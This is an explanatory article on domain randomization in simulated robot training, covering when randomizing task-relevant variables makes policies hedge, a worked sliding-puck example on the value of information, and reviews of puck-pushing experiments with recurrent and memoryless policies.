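# Randomizing a variable the task depends on, as a specification error in robot training

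## What domain randomization asks of a policy

Domain randomization is a technique for training robots in computer simulation. Some properties of the simulated world, such as the mass of an object or the friction of a floor, take new random values in every practice run, and the robot's learned behaviour has to work for all of these values. Roboticists hope it will then also work in the real world, whose exact properties nobody has measured. They have used domain randomization to train walking robots, racing drones and robot hands that handle objects.

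Domain randomization can go wrong when the randomized property affects what the robot should do. If the robot has no way to find out the property's current value, it learns a behaviour that fits few of the values well. This problem doesn't arise with properties that make no difference to what the robot should do, because a behaviour that ignores them loses nothing.

### Training in a simulator

The robot learns a *policy*, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. Nowadays this rule is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward, a formula that scores each moment of the robot's behaviour, for example by adding points for progress and deducting them for dropping things. One attempt at the task is an *episode*, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards, though most set-ups count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. Over a great many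 episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the return tends to rise.

Doing this on a physical machine is rarely practical. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) gives the usual reasons: exploratory actions can push the hardware into unsafe conditions, and the necessary data are expensive to collect. A simulator can run thousands of virtual robots at once without damaging any hardware. Engineers then move the trained policy to the real machine, a step called *sim-to-real transfer*.

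No simulator is exact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the sources of error. Real materials deform when they touch and alternate between sticking and slipping, but simulators use simplified contact models to save computing time. Masses and friction coefficients are hard to measure and change with wear. Real motors lag behind their commands and weaken as the battery drains. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting such inaccuracies and then fail on the robot. Friction is a common cause of such failures. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues), simulators often underestimate it, and the resulting motor commands can be too weak to move the real robot.

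One remedy is to improve the simulator, for instance through *system identification*, which means estimating a real system's physical properties from how it moves. The other is to accept that a gap will remain and train a policy that copes with it. Aljalbout and colleagues note that such a policy can either be insensitive to the simulator's parameters or detect them and react. Domain randomization can produce either kind, depending largely on what the policy observes.

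### The training objective

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic recipe. The designer chooses a set of simulator parameters and an interval for each. At the start of every episode, the simulator picks a value for each parameter from its interval, builds a world with those values, and runs the policy in it. The reward rule stays the same throughout. If training succeeds, the policy should handle the real world as one more variation.

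Write ξ for one complete set of parameter values, p(ξ) for the probability of drawing it, and J(π, ξ) for the return that policy π can expect in the world with those values. The training objective is then

J(π) = Σ p(ξ) · J(π, ξ)

where the sum runs over all possible ξ (for continuous ranges it becomes an integral). Training searches for the policy π with the highest J(π). In words: find the single policy that does best on average over all the worlds on the list, counting each world as often as it comes up.

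Domain randomization asks a policy to perform well on average across the randomized worlds. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, contrast this with the branch of control engineering that designs for the worst case. If there are ten equally likely worlds, a policy that scores 10 in nine of them and 0 in the last averages 9, so it beats a policy that scores 8 in all ten. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) warns that good average performance can be unacceptable where safety is at stake, because the dangerous conditions may carry little weight in the average.

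The word "single" matters just as much. The same π appears in every term of the sum, so the policy can treat heavy and light objects differently only if its observations differ between the two cases. The formula scores a policy only by its average, whether the policy reaches that average by ignoring ξ or by adjusting to ξ.

### The range as a specification

A table of randomization ranges works as a list of requirements for the policy. *SimVLA* (2026), a project that trains mobile robots to handle objects in simulated kitchens, draws the mass of an object uniformly between 0.1 and 0.5 kilograms, its colour from all mixtures of red, green and blue, and the height of a cabinet from a bell curve around 85 centimetres. The policy must therefore handle objects of 100 to 500 grams, in any colour, at cabinets of roughly standard height. Yonezawa and colleagues write more generally that the distribution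 "specifies the range of variations against which robustness is sought". The objective requires nothing of the policy outside that range, and *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that the real system lies inside it.

Designers often fill in this specification by defaulting to uniform sampling. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) treats a simulator with free parameters as an underspecified problem, and links uniform sampling to the principle of insufficient reason, which treats alternatives as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. This default is still a choice that affects the policy, because sampling mass uniformly from 100 to 500 grams gives the rare 500-gram object as much influence on the final behaviour as the common 200-gram one.

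A range can also represent either real variation or uncertainty about a fixed value. The robot may have to handle objects of many weights, or there may be one robot whose fixed joint friction nobody has measured. Muratore and colleagues note that the distribution can represent this second case, uncertainty. The objective treats the two cases alike, but the designer has different options. Measuring the joint friction once would permanently narrow its range. No measurement in advance removes the variety of objects, so the robot has to either determine each weight during the task or act without knowing it.

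The specification also includes how often each parameter is redrawn. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends redrawing each one on the timescale on which it varies in reality. An object's mass stays fixed within an episode, sensor noise changes with every reading, and a motor's response drifts slowly with heat and wear. The policy has time to infer a mass that stays fixed for the whole episode. If the simulator redrew the mass at every step, earlier observations would not help the policy estimate the current one.

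### Nuisance variables and task-relevant variables

A robot arm might have to lift a closed box from the floor. The box can weigh anywhere from 1 to 10 kilograms and be any colour.

Colour is a *nuisance variable* here, meaning that it changes from case to case but does not change which action is best. Weight may be a *task-relevant variable*, one that does change which action is best. Suppose the policy's only action is to choose one upward force for the arm to apply. A 10-kilogram box needs about 98 newtons just to leave the floor, but the same force would send a 1-kilogram box upwards at nine times the acceleration of gravity, so no single force is right for both.

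Whether a variable is task-relevant depends on the task, the available actions and the width of the range. If the policy commands a height, and a motor controller supplies whatever force the arm needs to get there, then "raise the gripper to one metre" is the right command for every box, as long as the motors are strong enough and the grip holds. Weight is then a nuisance variable. It also stops mattering if the range is narrow enough, since one force would do for boxes between 4.9 and 5.1 kilograms. Colour becomes task-relevant if red boxes go on the left shelf and blue ones on the right. Muratore and colleagues give the example that the mass of an idealized rolling ball has no influence on its motion, whereas the length of a pendulum is crucial for a robot that must keep it balanced.

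A variable can change a policy's score without changing the best action, and the two effects are easy to confuse. If the reward deducts points for energy, every policy scores lower on heavy boxes, even one that lifts them perfectly. But when the actions are height commands, the best action is the same for every weight, so weight remains a nuisance variable.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) gives a formal counterpart to this distinction. Some sets of worlds overlap enough that one rule from states to actions works in all of them. Others are incompatible, and a policy that sees only the present state has to compromise between them. In the extreme case, a motor's direction is reversed, so the command that moves the machine towards the goal in one world moves it away in the other.

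### Whether the policy can find out the value

Once a variable is task-relevant, everything turns on what the policy can learn about its current value.

The designer can give the network the box's weight, for example from a scale under the box. The result is an *informed policy*. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) observes that the problem then reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, with the weight as part of the state. Randomization is useful here because the reward favours more force for heavier boxes, and the network can learn that relationship only if the weights vary in training. The real robot also needs a scale, or some estimate of the weight.

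An *uninformed policy* does not receive the variable's value, but it may still be able to infer it. The arm can pull gently and register whether the box moves, provided the policy retains some of what it has just observed. Randomization again helps the designer, because a policy that tests and adjusts scores higher on average than one that does not. Fujinami and colleagues give a simple example in which a number x has to stay near zero. At each step the system multiplies x by a, which is either 1.1 or −1.1, and then adds a correction from the controller. If the correction is a fixed multiple k of the present x, each step multiplies x by a + k, which has to lie between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1 that requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1; for a = −1.1 it requires a k between 0.1 and 2.1. No k satisfies both. Yet a correction of −0.21 times the *previous* x stabilizes both systems, because the previous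 value, together with the present one, carries information about the sign of a. The two controllers face the same variable over the same range and differ only in what they observe.

Finally, the policy may have neither the value nor any way to infer it, for example because it must choose a force before the gripper touches the box. It then applies the same force to every box. During training, episodes with heavy boxes push that force up, episodes with light boxes push it down, and it settles where the average return is highest. This is *hedging*, choosing one action as a compromise across all values of a variable that the policy cannot determine. A force of 55 newtons leaves every box above 5.6 kilograms on the floor and still jerks the lightest ones upwards. Depending on the reward, the best compromise may also be a force that works well for one part of the mass range and fails for the rest.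 *Physical AI* describes the same conflict in stored training data, where an action that is correct for a heavy load becomes a wrong label once the data no longer includes the load.

Under this arrangement, hedging is optimal for the training objective, so further training will not remove it. The loss, known as the value of information, is the gap in average score between the best policy given the variable and the best policy without it. Wide ranges also make policies cautious by making learning harder. Yonezawa and colleagues note that a larger network and more data can in principle offset that difficulty. Neither can make up for observations that contain no information about weight.

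Hedging is not always a mistake. If the real robot will have no way of sensing the weight either, the designer should want a sensible compromise. Hedging becomes a *specification error*, a training set-up that requires something other than what its designer wants, when the designer meant the arm to lift each box properly and a scale, a gentle tug or a narrower range of weights would have allowed it. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) similarly tells designers that a hidden physical variable must be inferable from the observations, supplied through memory, or handled robustly without being observed.

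*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that under domain randomization the agent typically cannot access the drawn values. But listing a variable in the table of ranges does not establish that it is relevant to the task or hidden from the policy. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) points out that different parameter values may lead to nearly the same motion in the situations the robot actually reaches, or that the robot's present state may already reveal which value was drawn.

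### A visible cue that loses its meaning

Randomization can also do harm when the policy can observe the variable. Suppose a warehouse packs heavy goods in brown crates and light goods in white cartons, and the designer, treating colour as a nuisance, randomizes it independently of weight. The policy observes colour in every episode, but colour doesn't predict weight in the simulator, so using it earns no reward and the trained policy ignores it. The policy still ignores colour in the warehouse, where it would have been a good guide to the force needed.

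Muratore and colleagues report that the vast majority of methods draw each parameter separately, which is simple but loses any correlation between parameters. *Physical AI* recommends that designers make such dependencies explicit, such as the one between a material's appearance and its friction. Lee warns that strongly inconsistent combinations of parameters can teach "the wrong invariances".

The loss is often small. *SimVLA* draws colour and mass from separate distributions, which seems reasonable in a kitchen because a red mug weighs about as much as a blue one. A policy that learned an accidental link between colour and weight in the simulator would make mistakes in another house. Whether to keep or break such a link depends on whether it holds where the robot will work.

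## A sliding puck worked by hand

A sliding puck shows in a few lines of arithmetic what hedging costs and what removes the cost. The policy has to make the puck stop on a mark 1 metre away, and its only choice is the launch speed v. Friction slows the puck at a constant rate μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between puck and table and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). The puck therefore stops after a distance

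d = v²/(2μg)

The puck's mass does not appear because a heavier puck presses harder on the table and meets more friction, but also needs proportionally more force to slow down. Mass is therefore a nuisance variable here. Arndt, Hazara and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation*, found much the same when they trained a robot arm to shoot hockey pucks at a target. Changing the mass made no significant difference to how well their policies adapted, while friction had a crucial effect on where the puck went.

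The launch speed v can be expressed as x = v²/(2g), the height the puck would reach if launched straight up at that speed. Then d = x/μ, and choosing a speed amounts to choosing x. In each episode the simulator draws μ = 0.1 (a slippery table) or μ = 0.3 (a rough one) with equal chance. The right launch is x = 0.1 metres (about 1.4 m/s) on the slippery table and x = 0.3 metres (about 2.4 m/s) on the rough one. An informed policy chooses the matching x and always hits the target.

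An uninformed policy with a single shot and no clue to the friction has to use one x for both tables.

### Three ways to hedge

Suppose the reward is 1 if the puck stops within 0.1 metres of the mark and 0 otherwise. Any x from 0.09 to 0.11 earns the reward on the slippery table, and any x from 0.27 to 0.33 earns it on the rough one. The two intervals don't overlap, so the best policy picks a value from one of them and succeeds half the time, which is called *betting on one value*. With x = 0.1, the puck stops exactly on the mark on the slippery table but after only 0.33 metres on the rough one. If 60% of the episodes had slippery tables, the best policy would always choose an x that works on the slippery table.

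Designers more often use a continuous range, which lowers the chance of success. If μ were uniform between 0.1 and 0.3, the best launch would be x = 0.27. It succeeds for frictions from about 0.245 to 0.3, which is 27% of the episodes.

Now suppose the reward is the negative of the squared distance from the mark. On the two-table version the average squared error is

½(10x − 1)² + ½(x/0.3 − 1)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 0.12. The puck stops at 1.2 metres on the slippery table and 0.4 metres on the rough one, missing the 0.1-metre zone both times. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, and their mean is 0.20. This launch is an *average compromise*, and it is softer than the launch suited to the average friction, x = 0.2. That launch would stop the puck at 2 metres or 0.67 metres, with a mean squared error of 0.56, because launching too hard on the slippery table misses by much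 more than launching too softly on the rough one.

Finally, the designer may care only about the larger of the two misses. That miss is smallest when the overshoot on one table equals the shortfall on the other, so 10x − 1 = 1 − x/0.3, which gives x = 0.15. The puck then stops at 1.5 or 0.5 metres, missing by half a metre on either table. This *worst-case compromise* requires a different training objective, which *Learning When to Stop* (2026) assigns to a separate field, robust reinforcement learning.

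| What the designer scores | Best x | Stop, slippery table | Stop, rough table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within 0.1 m | 0.10 (or 0.30) | 1.0 m | 0.33 m | hits half the time |
| Mean squared error | 0.12 | 1.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.20 m² |
| Worst-case error | 0.15 | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Any of these, with μ known | 0.10 or 0.30 to match | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | always hits |

The best forecast also depends on the scoring rule. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that a forecaster who has to give a single number for an uncertain quantity should give the mean of its probability distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. The puck problem is a forecasting problem too, because a launch x misses the mark by x/μ − 1 metres, which equals (x − μ)/μ, the relative error of x as a forecast of μ. For the average *absolute* relative error, Gneiting's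 solution is a median in which each value is weighted by its probability divided by its size. The slippery table then counts three times as much as the rough one, so the best launch is x = 0.1, which is right only for the slippery table and misses by 0.33 metres on average.

A designer can therefore end up with a bet without intending one. Arndt and colleagues used the reward −e² − log(e + 0.001), where e is the distance from the target in metres. The logarithm makes the reward peak sharply at the target, at about 6.9 for a perfect stop compared with 1.6 for a stop 20 centimetres away. Over the two tables, the reward averages about 0.9 for the compromise x = 0.12 and about 3.4 for the bet x = 0.1. Although it contains a squared error, it favours a policy that is perfect on one table and far off on the other.

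### The value of information

The cost of not knowing the friction is the difference between two averages:

value of information = E[max V(x, μ)] − max E[V(x, μ)]

V(x, μ) is the score of launch x at friction μ, E is the average over the frictions the simulator draws, and max means choosing the best x. In the first term x is chosen after μ is known, so it can differ from table to table, while in the second term the same x is used at every friction.

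Under the hit-or-miss reward, the informed policy scores 1 and the best uninformed policy scores 0.5, so the value of information is 0.5. Under squared error, they score 0 and −0.20, so the value is 0.20. The formula doesn't apply directly to the worst-case criterion, because it doesn't involve an average, but the corresponding loss is half a metre.

Ronald Howard set out this measure in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*, using the example of a construction company preparing a sealed bid. He asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest competing bid. His answer was the expected profit when bidding with that knowledge minus the expected profit when bidding without it. On this measure, information has a positive value only if it is new to the decision-maker and can change the decision. Knowing the puck's mass cannot change the decision, so it has no value however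 widely the simulator varies the mass.

The value also falls to zero when the friction range is narrow enough. Under the hit-or-miss reward, the scoring zone runs from 0.9 to 1.1 metres, so one launch can score on two tables as long as the larger friction is at most 1.22 times the smaller. For frictions of 0.10 and 0.12, a launch of x = 0.109 sends the puck 1.09 and 0.91 metres.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines the sim-to-real gap as the score of the best policy for the real system minus the score of the trained policy, both measured on the real system. For the launch x = 0.12 under squared error, that gap is 0.04 if the real table is slippery and 0.36 if it is rough. The value of information, 0.20, is the mean of these two gaps, so it doesn't show how large the gap is on the robot's actual table.

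### A second shot

If the policy shoots twice on the same table and can see where the first puck stopped, the first shot reveals the friction, because d = x/μ. If x = 0.12 sent the puck 0.4 metres, the next launch should be 0.12/0.4 = 0.3, and if it sent the puck 1.2 metres, the next should be 0.12/1.2 = 0.1. Dividing the last x by the distance reached gives the right launch for every friction, including values the simulator never drew, without a separate estimate of μ. The second shot has no error, so the mean squared error per shot drops from 0.20 to 0.10. Over ten shots it would be 0.02.

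As with the box, the policy has to remember its first attempt, and μ has to stay the same for both attempts. A memoryless policy would choose x = 0.12 both times. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* accordingly treats the randomized parameter as hidden and looks for the best policy among those that use the whole history of the episode.

The first shot should be the same as in the one-shot game, because every launch is equally informative. That changes if the policy learns only whether it hit. The compromise x = 0.12 misses the scoring zone on both tables, so the policy knows no more on the second shot than on the first, and the total squared error is 0.40. If the first launch is x = 0.11 instead, the puck stops at the edge of the zone on the slippery table and well short of it on the rough one, so a hit means slippery and a miss means rough. The squared error is slightly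 more than 0.20 on the first shot and zero on the second. With poor feedback, a policy can therefore gain by giving up some early accuracy to find out which environment it is in.

Usually, though, just attempting the task is informative. *Domain Curiosity* (2021) tested this in a simulated sliding task with unknown friction. It used data from different exploration methods to predict how a puck would move. Purpose-built exploration gave much better predictions than random movement, but only slightly better ones than ordinary attempts at the target.

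Robots need more shots than the formula suggests. In *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation*, Van der Merwe and Jha (2025) hid the friction and the puck's radius from a simulated arm that had to strike a puck to a fixed goal. They write that succeeding on the first try is often not feasible in such tasks. After each attempt, a language model received the remaining error and about twenty examples of past corrections, then proposed a change to the stroke. After 20 attempts, the best shot was 1.3 centimetres off on average, against 3.7 centimetres for random changes. The model's inputs rely on the same idea as the division above, that a puck that falls short needs a harder push whatever its properties.

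A policy that performs well across a range of frictions without adjustment can be a poor starting point for adaptation. Arndt and colleagues compared a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization to one trained with meta-learning, which here means training a policy to perform well *after* a few rounds of adjustment. In simulation, they varied friction from 0.15 to 0.95 and updated both networks after every 16 shots. The domain-randomized policy was better before any update, as the one-shot calculation would suggest, because it had been trained to do well without adjustment. After some updates, the meta-learned policy was consistently better. On a real robot with a high-friction puck, updates did not improve the domain-randomized policy at all, and the team had to stop one run because its shots had become unsuitable.

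The informative shots can also come before training. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, recorded five random hits on a real whiteboard and searched for the simulator settings that best explained them. They searched friction values between 0.2 and 0.75, and the fit settled near 0.35 in one direction and 0.23 in the other, with almost no spread. Policies trained on the fitted values stopped the puck significantly closer to the target than policies trained on uniform ranges picked at random from the search space. Another method that fitted essentially a single value did just as well. Tiboni and colleagues attribute this to the one-shot format, in which the policy gets no feedback once the stick has hit the puck and so can make little use of a spread of frictions in training.

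Measurements taken beforehand are less help in curling, because the ice changes during a match. *An adaptive deep reinforcement learning framework enables curling robots with human-like performance* (Won and Lee, 2020) describes Curly, a robot that learns from each throw and corrects the following ones (UPI, 2020). Curly won three of four official matches against expert human teams. An earlier throw shows the state of the ice only approximately, but using that estimate is still much better than using a fixed compromise.

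### Pushing the puck all the way

The policy could also keep its hand on the puck. The puck then moves with the hand, and the policy chooses where the hand stops instead of choosing a launch speed. Roboticists call such a push *quasi-static*. *Joint Inference of Kinematic and Force Trajectories with Visuo-Tactile Sensing* (2019) describes it as a push strong enough to overcome friction and maintain a velocity, but not to accelerate the object. The survey *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019) defines it as a push in which the object moves only while the robot pushes it.

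The hand still has to push three times as hard on the rough table as on the slippery one, but the best stopping point is almost the same. After the hand stops, the puck slides a further v²/(2μg). At a hand speed of 0.1 m/s, that is 5 millimetres on the slippery table and 1.7 on the rough one. A policy that ignores μ and stops the hand 3.4 millimetres before the mark misses the mark by less than 2 millimetres on either table.

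How much friction matters depends on the release speed. A puck released at 0.77 m/s slides another 0.3 or 0.1 metres, depending on the table. If the hand stops at 0.8 metres, the puck ends at 1.1 or 0.9 metres, just inside the scoring zone either way. So under the hit-or-miss reward, information about friction has zero value for any release slower than about 0.77 m/s. It has value for faster releases, and a shot from the starting line is the extreme case.

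Pushing the puck instead of striking it requires the arm to reach the mark. A strike can send the puck beyond the arm's reach, which is one reason Van der Merwe and Jha give for using dynamic motions. In two dimensions, a pushed object may also turn. *Let's Push Things Forward* notes that the pressure distribution between object and surface, which affects this motion, is generally unknown.

### A mat whose colour gives the friction away

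In the single-shot task, suppose the table has a coloured mat, blue if slippery and green if rough, in both the simulator and reality. A policy that sees the colour can learn to launch at x = 0.1 on blue and x = 0.3 on green, and it always hits. The policy isn't given the friction, but the colour identifies it, so the policy recovers the full value of 0.5 or 0.20.

Now the designer draws the colour independently of the friction, as with the warehouse crates. A mat of either colour is equally likely to be slippery or rough, so the best launch is x = 0.12 on both. The real mats are still blue when slippery and green when rough, but the trained policy misses on every one. The designer has not changed the friction range, the reward or the policy's inputs.

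The designer gains protection against a misleading colour. When the colour is wrong, a policy that has learned to rely on it completely sends the puck 3 metres on a slippery green mat, or 0.33 metres on a rough blue one. The mean squared error in such cases is 2.2, eleven times that of the compromise, so relying completely on the colour beats ignoring it only if the colours are wrong less than 9% of the time.

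A policy trained on colours that are right 90% of the time has a mean squared error of about 0.12, compared with 0.20 for ignoring the colour and 0.22 for trusting it completely. It launches at about x = 0.102 on blue and at x = 0.2 on green. The green launch is well below the 0.3 that suits a rough mat, because a harder shot would go much too far on the occasional slippery green mat. A designer who knows roughly how reliable the colour is can build that into the simulator by matching colour to friction in nine episodes out of ten and mismatching them in the tenth.

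## Pushing a puck with a robot arm

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a seven-joint Fetch arm in simulation to push a puck to a target, varying the puck's friction over a fifty-fold range. On the real robot, their best policy, which had a memory, brought the puck to its target in 89% of trials. A memoryless policy trained with the same randomization succeeded in 67%.

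### Ninety-five random parameters

Each episode starts with the puck at a random place on the table and a new random target. About 25 times a second, the policy receives the target and 52 numbers describing the joints, the gripper and the puck, including their velocities. It outputs a change in the angle of each joint. The reward is 0 when the puck is within 7 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. Because this reward gives no guidance while the puck is far from the target, the team also replayed failed episodes as if the target had been the place the puck reached.

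The simulator draws 95 parameters at random, most of them describing the arm.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 |
| Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 N·s/m |
| Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Strength of the joint controllers' response | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
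| Average extra delay between actions | 1 to 8 milliseconds |

The simulator also adds noise to every observation. The noise and the exact delay change at every step, while the other values stay the same for the whole episode.

The simulator samples friction, masses, damping and controller strength uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so friction is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 2 and 4. Half of the friction values fall below about 0.7. With ordinary uniform sampling, only about 12% would, and the policy would train mostly on tables with implausibly high friction.

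In the worked example, friction hardly mattered once the hand stayed on the puck, but that hand stopped exactly where the policy commanded. The Fetch policy only sets target joint angles. How far the arm moves depends on its controllers, the damping of its joints and the resistance of the puck, so hidden quantities affect even a slow push.

### How a recurrent network infers the dynamics

A memoryless network computes each action from only the current state and the target. A *recurrent* network also carries a memory, which is a set of numbers, from one step to the next. Peng and colleagues used 128 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which learn what to keep in memory and what to overwrite.

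A single push shows how this memory can come to reflect friction:

1. The policy requests a movement of the arm.
2. The simulator moves the arm and the puck according to the episode's hidden values.
3. The memory units receive the new state together with the request that led to it. They already hold a summary of the earlier states.
4. The memory changes according to the result. A puck that barely moved after a strong request leaves different numbers behind than a puck that shot ahead.
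5. The rest of the network combines the memory with the present state and the target, and requests the next movement. It can push harder after the first result and more gently after the second.

Training strengthens whatever memory contents lead to better pushes, without anyone specifying what the network should store. Peng and colleagues describe this as system identification embedded in the policy. An explicit version would train a separate module to predict named parameters, such as mass and friction, and pass them to the policy. Peng and colleagues preferred the implicit version because the explicit one requires the designer to decide in advance which parameters matter, and those parameters may not describe the real system well.

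They also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the real puck, a change that the simulator did not model directly. The packet reduced the friction, and its contents shifted the contact in irregular ways. The recurrent policy still succeeded in 91% of trials.

### A critic that receives the hidden values

The training algorithm uses a second network, the value function or *critic*, to estimate the return that will follow an action, and it adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Peng and colleagues gave the critic all the true parameter values and called it an "omniscient critic". They did not give these values to the policy, because nobody knows them for the real robot. The critic can use them because it is needed only during training.

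In the worked example of the puck on two tables, giving the critic the friction makes its feedback to the policy less noisy. A launch of x = 0.12 scores −0.04 on the slippery table and −0.36 on the rough one. A critic that isn't given the friction can at best predict the average, −0.20, so its prediction is off by 0.16 on either table. With the friction, it can predict both scores exactly.

A policy trained with an informed critic still doesn't know which table it is on. At x = 0.12, the critic's feedback is to launch more softly on the slippery table and harder on the rough one. These corrections are equally strong (a slope of 4 in each direction), so they cancel for a policy that has one shot and no information about the table, and it keeps its compromise. With memory, the corrections to the second shot no longer cancel, because one applies after a long first shot and the other after a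 short one. The policy can then learn a different response to each.

Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, for policies that choose actions with learned probabilities. The critic can receive any extra signal about the hidden state without changing the average direction of the policy's updates, as long as it also receives the history that the policy receives. The signal can make the updates less noisy, but it does not change the objective. The theorem does not directly cover Peng and colleagues' policy, which picks one action instead of assigning probabilities, but their critic had its own memory and also received the parameters.

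### Results on the real robot

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Memoryless, plus the last 8 states and actions | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Memoryless | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomization | 0.51 | 0.0 | 10 |

The memoryless policy did fairly well because its input included the puck's position, so it could keep correcting. The short history added little. Eight steps of history cover only about a third of a second, so the effect of an early push soon drops out of the input.

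In the few robot trials, the recurrent policy failed 3 times in 28 and the memoryless one 4 times in 12. If the two were equally good, a result at least that unfavourable to the memoryless policy would still occur about one time in ten. The recurrent policy also did better in simulation, but by a smaller margin. Peng and colleagues did not train a policy that received the true parameters, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the value of information the memory recovered.

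They then trained recurrent policies with some of the parameters fixed and tested them on the robot. Fixing the puck's friction cut the success rate from 0.89 to 0.48, over 27 trials. Fixing the masses of the arm's segments gave 0.64, fixing the time between actions gave 0.29, and removing the observation noise gave 0.25. A network trained with fixed friction still has its memory, but training does not reward using it to detect friction.

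Removing the wide friction range would probably have been the wrong way to improve on the memoryless policy's 0.67, though a designer who saw only that result might have tried it. The recurrent policy did better with the same ranges, and it did much worse when friction was held fixed in training. A set-up can therefore fail because the policy lacks information rather than because of the randomization.

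Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They compared the best policy with memory, trained on a finite set of random worlds, to the policy that is optimal for the real world. Over an episode of H steps, the trained policy's total shortfall grows at most roughly as the square root of H. The upper limit on the shortfall per step is about half as large in an episode four times as long, because the policy spends a smaller share of the episode finding out which world it is in. Without memory, or without randomization, the worst-case shortfall per step does not shrink as episodes get longer.

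The proof assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited time, so it can recover from any early mistake. Pushing nearly meets this condition, because the arm can reach around an overshot puck and push it back, but a task that allows only one attempt does not. The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy.

### Random forces in place of random physics

Training often falls short of the best policy, which may explain much of an apparently contrary result. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) compared several transfer methods on a Sawyer arm that had to reach for a point, push a puck, and slide an object to a goal by tilting a plate. They limited tuning for each task because they suspected that published successes depended on extensive tuning.

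Their simplest alternative to randomized physics was *random force injection*, which keeps the simulator's physical parameters fixed and adds a random force, averaging zero, to the moving parts at every step. The designer sets 7 to 13 force ranges instead of the distributions of 31 to 67 physical parameters, and tuning took a few hours instead of several days.

These are their success rates for pushing, with 21 robot trials per policy:

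| Training | Memoryless, simulation | Memoryless, robot | Recurrent, simulation | Recurrent, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Randomized physics | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Random forces | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Across all three tasks, Valassakis and colleagues found that no method was clearly best, but random forces did at least as well as randomized physics, and the methods that tried to infer the dynamics did worse. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues later used random forces to emulate randomized physics for walking robots in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (2024).

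A recurrent network can always ignore its memory and act like a memoryless one, so the best recurrent policy cannot be worse than the best memoryless policy. Yet under random forces, the recurrent policy reached 0.33 in simulation, while the memoryless one reached 1.0. That is a failure of training, and it occurred before any test on a real robot. Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy scored 0.91 in simulation, so the two studies tested very different recurrent policies. The later study is better evidence that memory is hard to train than that it has no value.

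Fujinami and colleagues offer one remedy for this difficulty in the much simpler setting of linear control. Their algorithm starts with a short memory and gradually lengthens it until one controller stabilizes all the sampled systems. They prove that training then reaches the best controller of its kind if the systems are similar enough.

The simulators also differed in how closely they matched the real arm. Valassakis and colleagues first fitted the simulated arm's controller settings, damping and joint friction to the real arm's movements, so random forces had to cover only the remaining error. A policy that watches the puck and corrects its position can handle small disturbances without identifying their cause. Peng and colleagues did little calibration, and their simulated arm followed visibly different paths from the real one when given the same commands. A policy facing that larger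 mismatch has more to gain from working out how its arm responds.

Noise had opposite effects in the two studies. When Peng and colleagues removed observation noise from training, their policy's success fell by more than half. When Valassakis and colleagues added sensor noise and delays to their random forces, the memoryless policy's success at pushing fell from 0.81 to 0.38. They suspect better tuning could fix this.

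The later study also required the puck to be within 3 centimetres of the target for the last half second, while Peng and colleagues required it to be within 7 centimetres at the end of the episode. The stricter test can lower the scores, but it does not explain why memoryless policies did better than recurrent ones under the same test.

Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their episodes were too short for the recurrent policies to gather useful information. This is a weak explanation for pushing, because their pushing episodes lasted 8 seconds (80 steps), while Peng and colleagues trained on episodes of about 4 seconds (100 steps). Valassakis and colleagues also point out, as Smirnov and colleagues do, that different parameter values can produce the same motion. This is a serious problem for a module that has to estimate the parameters, but it matters less for a policy, which only has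 to distinguish worlds that require different actions.

### Hidden properties in recent manipulation work

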